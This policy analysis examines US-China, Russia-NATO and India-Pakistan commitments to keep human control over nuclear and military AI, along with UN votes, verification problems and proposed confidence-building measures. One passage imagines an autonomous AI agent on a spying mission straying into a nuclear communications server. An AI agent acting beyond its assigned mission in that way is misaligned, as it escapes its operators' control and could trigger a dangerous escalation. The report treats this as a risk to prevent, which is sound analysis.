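Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares this wording with later texts. The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that detects a launch, selects reports for the president or suggests targets. It also does not restrict conventional drones that could search for the other side's missile launchers.

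China has since used broader language, including in its arms control white paper of November 2025. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. That principle would apply to conventional drones as well as nuclear missiles. But no army can have a person approve every movement of a drone, so each government would have to decide how much control is enough.

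Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Washington in September 2026. In its summary of the meeting, China said that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced in its own summary a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Lonergan classes both measures as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they do not limit either country's technology and include no means of enforcement or verification.

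The latest understanding is the broadest and the least formal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke only of "major" military actions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted.

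| Date and source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, targeting and conventional attacks on nuclear forces |
| September 2026, Chinese summary | "AI must be kept under human control" | Which systems, which decisions and how much control |
| September 2026, American summary | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | What counts as an incident and who has to answer |
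| November 2026, Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | What counts as major and what the human has to do |

"Involved" is also weaker than "control". A commander who approved an air campaign would be involved in it even if software then chose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

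In two years, these agreements have expanded from nuclear use to military operations in general, but the record of them has become weaker. Both governments included the first in their written summaries, while the latest rests on one official's recollection. The basic idea has survived a change of US president, which suggests that neither government thinks it gives up much by agreeing to it. Precise limits would probably be harder to agree on. Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two countries have a special responsibility to govern military AI, but that strategic rivalry hinders genuine dialogue.

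### Russia and NATO

In July 2022, NATO's three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, made a more demanding promise in a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should cover at least some of the analysis that reaches a leader, which the Lima wording leaves out. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that no government has fully spelled out which actions this covers.

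GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China did so in Lima six months later, at least for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, according to Su and colleagues. The closest thing to one is a December 2024 interview in which General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". He also said that his force had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing, even for routine tasks.

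Karakaev's remark suggests that Russian practice may be close to NATO's. Western studies also find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central to nuclear decisions. But the word "currently" allows for a change once the technology improves. A pledge would make such a change politically harder. Russia has also resisted definitions in UN talks on autonomous weapons, where it has rejected the term "meaningful" control and any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement".

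Trump, Xi and President Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Ozimek compared the versions published by the three governments and found that they differ mainly in the order of the names.

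Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* says the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. If they did, they left it out of the declaration. Russia may have objected to including AI, or nobody may have proposed including it in a text agreed around a meeting of about 70 minutes. The omission is weak evidence of Russia's position, though consistent with Russia's reluctance elsewhere.

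Ronald Reagan used the sentence on nuclear war in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in a joint statement the following year. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated it in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), less than eight weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Britain and France joined that statement but had no part in the Shenzhen declaration. If the new dialogue includes only three countries, it will leave out two of the nuclear forces that Russia faces in Europe. The declaration gave no date or format for the talks and did not propose a replacement for New START.

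### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have no joint statement on AI, but they have older arrangements for reducing the risk of nuclear war. A hotline has connected their directors of military operations since 1971, and in 2004 the two countries agreed to set up another between their foreign secretaries to prevent misunderstandings over nuclear issues. Under an agreement signed in 2005, each gives the other at least three days' notice of a ballistic missile test. In a 1988 agreement, each promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after they bombed each other's air bases.

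The record is encouraging because India and Pakistan have kept narrow promises even when relations were terrible. Each side can easily check whether the other is keeping these promises, because a site has a fixed position and a test has a date. But the agreements leave large gaps. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, so India would not have had to announce even a planned test of the BrahMos, the type of missile it fired into Pakistan by mistake in 2022. The agreement on nuclear sites covers installations such as reactors and fuel plants, but not mobile launchers.

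None of these arrangements mentions AI, and the two governments are not publicly known to have held official talks on military AI. Their last known round of expert talks on nuclear confidence-building was in December 2012. Indian officials have avoided the subject even with outsiders, though Su and colleagues cite retired Indian military analysts who argue against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Pakistan, however, has endorsed an international text on human control.

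The existing agreements could help with AI without any new principle. For example, each air force could enter the nuclear installations on the other's list into its targeting software as prohibited targets. The lists are secret, so engineers would need clearance to handle them, but neither country would have to reveal anything new to the other. Extending test notices to cruise missiles and large drones would also help prevent warning software from classifying a test as an attack.

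### Votes and summits

In multilateral forums, nuclear-armed states have often opposed texts that resemble their own promises. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the record of the Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the UN's summary, the resolution demands "human control and oversight" of these systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. An Assembly committee had approved the draft in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* identifies the United States and Russia as opponents.

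The American vote looks inconsistent with the 2022 pledge to keep a human "in the loop", but there are two likely reasons for it. The resolution applies to whole command systems, whereas the pledge applies to actions that the United States considers critical. The resolution's preamble also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which a government that relies on deterrence may not want to endorse. The vote is therefore poor evidence that Washington wants to automate nuclear decisions, though it does show that Washington prefers to choose its own wording.

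Votes on a broader resolution on military AI show more clearly how positions have changed. In the 2024 committee vote, 165 states supported it and only North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to the United Nations. When the Assembly voted on a new version in December 2025, 167 states voted in favour, and the United States, Israel and Burundi joined North Korea and Russia in voting against. China, India, Pakistan, Britain and France were not among the opponents or the five states that abstained. The main division was therefore not between rivals within each region, since the United States and Russia both voted against the new version and India and Pakistan did not oppose each other.

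In September 2024, France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed a text from the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that included "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. China and India did not endorse it, although China agreed to similar wording with President Biden two months later. China apparently finds the principle easier to accept in a bilateral understanding with the United States than in a multilateral text. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported the final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

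States without nuclear weapons can also object to promises of human control. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped a sentence on human control from its 2023 political declaration on military AI while seeking other governments' support. Some officials feared that the sentence would make nuclear use seem acceptable as long as a person ordered it. Wider disagreements over nuclear weapons can also block cooperation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that the NPT review conference of May 2026 ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

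### Why "human control" is easy to endorse and hard to verify

Leaders lose little by promising to keep a power they already want to keep, and the promise leaves each state free to define control. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises a system that acts unless someone stops it. The United States requires a human in the loop for critical nuclear actions but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous conventional weapons. Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

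The same rule can produce very different amounts of human control. Suppose two command centres both keep a human in the loop by requiring an officer to approve each warning before it reaches the leader, and each centre receives 1,000 false warnings over many years. If officers in the first centre have time and independent sensors, they may reject all but one. If officers in the second have learned to trust the software, they may pass 500 on to the leader.

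Inspectors would have great difficulty telling the two apart. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and that number would not change as soon as they left, whereas an operator can change a software setting in seconds. Inspectors with access to the code might also find weaknesses that their own government could exploit in a cyberattack, so no nuclear-armed state is likely to show it to them. Even if they could read the code, they would not learn how carefully a frightened officer would check its output.

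Short warning times make the problem worst in South Asia. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, a person could formally make the judgement but could do little more than accept or reject what a screen displayed.

Some experts therefore regard pledges without benchmarks as "little more than an illusion of safety". This is too harsh if it means the pledges are worthless, because a pledge may restrain the state that makes it. An officer who opposes automating a launch procedure can cite a president's public promise, and a government that broke the promise would risk embarrassment if the change leaked. But a rival state cannot safely base its own alert level on such a promise.

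States could make the promise easier to check by turning it into procedures. They could declare how many people must confirm a warning, require two independent types of sensor, or promise a minimum time for human assessment. Observers might see parts of these procedures in an exercise, but they could not be sure that crews would follow them in a war.

### The leading proposals, region by region

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the US and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition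 of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times.

Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI in October 2025, propose a longer list of measures for all nuclear-armed states. It includes a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles, better hotlines, and reviews in which each state checks its own nuclear systems for dangerous faults. The table applies the main ideas from both lists to the three regions.

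| Proposal | United States and China | Russia and NATO | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous cyberattacks on nuclear command | Most useful here, because forces share networks | A 1989 agreement offers a partial precedent | India would need the same promise from China |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Agreed in principle, but China may not answer | Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963; allies need to be included | Lines exist, but missiles arrive too soon |
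| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Cheap, because neither is known to have one | Would affect Russia's Poseidon | Cheap, because neither is known to have one |
| Rules for uncrewed vehicles | Could extend a 2014 naval code | Could extend cold war agreements, with allies included | Could extend a 1991 airspace agreement |
| Reviews of a state's own systems | Possible without an agreement | Possible without an agreement | Possible without an agreement |

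The rule on cyberattacks addresses a serious danger in East Asia but does not cover accidental intrusions by AI agents. An agent on an ordinary spying mission could enter a nuclear communications server by accident, even though nobody had decided to attack nuclear command. To prevent this, the two governments would have to keep autonomous agents away from those networks altogether. Each would have to tell the other which networks to avoid, and that information would also help an attacker.

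In the Euro-Atlantic, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted part of this idea in their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which restricted interference with each other's command networks in peacetime. A new version would have to account for allies and for Ukraine, which has its own reasons to attack Russian networks. In South Asia, a promise between India and Pakistan would not cover China, which India would also suspect after an intrusion.

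A hotline would let a government say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use one quickly. She argues that Chinese officials will not talk to Washington until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Beijing could reduce this delay by authorising duty officers to send a few agreed messages. The government receiving the call would still need evidence, because a deliberate attacker would also have reason to claim that the attack was an accident. Technical details that helped the victim find and remove the intruder would be more convincing than an apology.

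The ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would be easiest for China, India, Pakistan and the United States to accept, since none of them is publicly known to have such weapons. Russia would have to abandon Poseidon or show that a person could control it underwater, which it has little reason to do. Su and colleagues think the ban might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise describe a nuclear drone as conventional. That would make the ban harder to accept for any air force developing large combat drones.

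Rules for encounters would be easier to verify, because each side could see what the other's vehicles did. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and China, France, Russia and the United States have joined a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters in the western Pacific. Governments could add rules on how close a drone may come to a missile submarine's base and how to return a captured vehicle. India and Pakistan could build on their 1991 agreement to keep combat aircraft at least 10 kilometres from each other's airspace, which they wrote before either had armed drones. Such rules would be most useful before a conflict, since neither country would observe them during one.

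Researchers at Perry World House are more hopeful about agreements on AI than many arms control specialists. They argue that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so rules agreed now would still matter for years. They also point out that companies already publish some testing standards, which governments could adopt without exposing secret programmes. NATO bought Maven in six months, which is evidence that armed forces can sometimes move quickly, though buying software takes less time than changing how headquarters work.

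Reviews of a state's own systems face the fewest political obstacles. The United States began one in 2022, and Su and colleagues suggest that future reviews should look for AI failures and threats to data. India could test, without telling Pakistan, how its warning software reacts to a forged radar track, and Pakistan would be safer if India found and repaired a fault. But Pakistan might not know about the repair and could not verify it, so the review would reduce the risk of an Indian mistake more than it would reduce Pakistan's fear of an Indian first strike.
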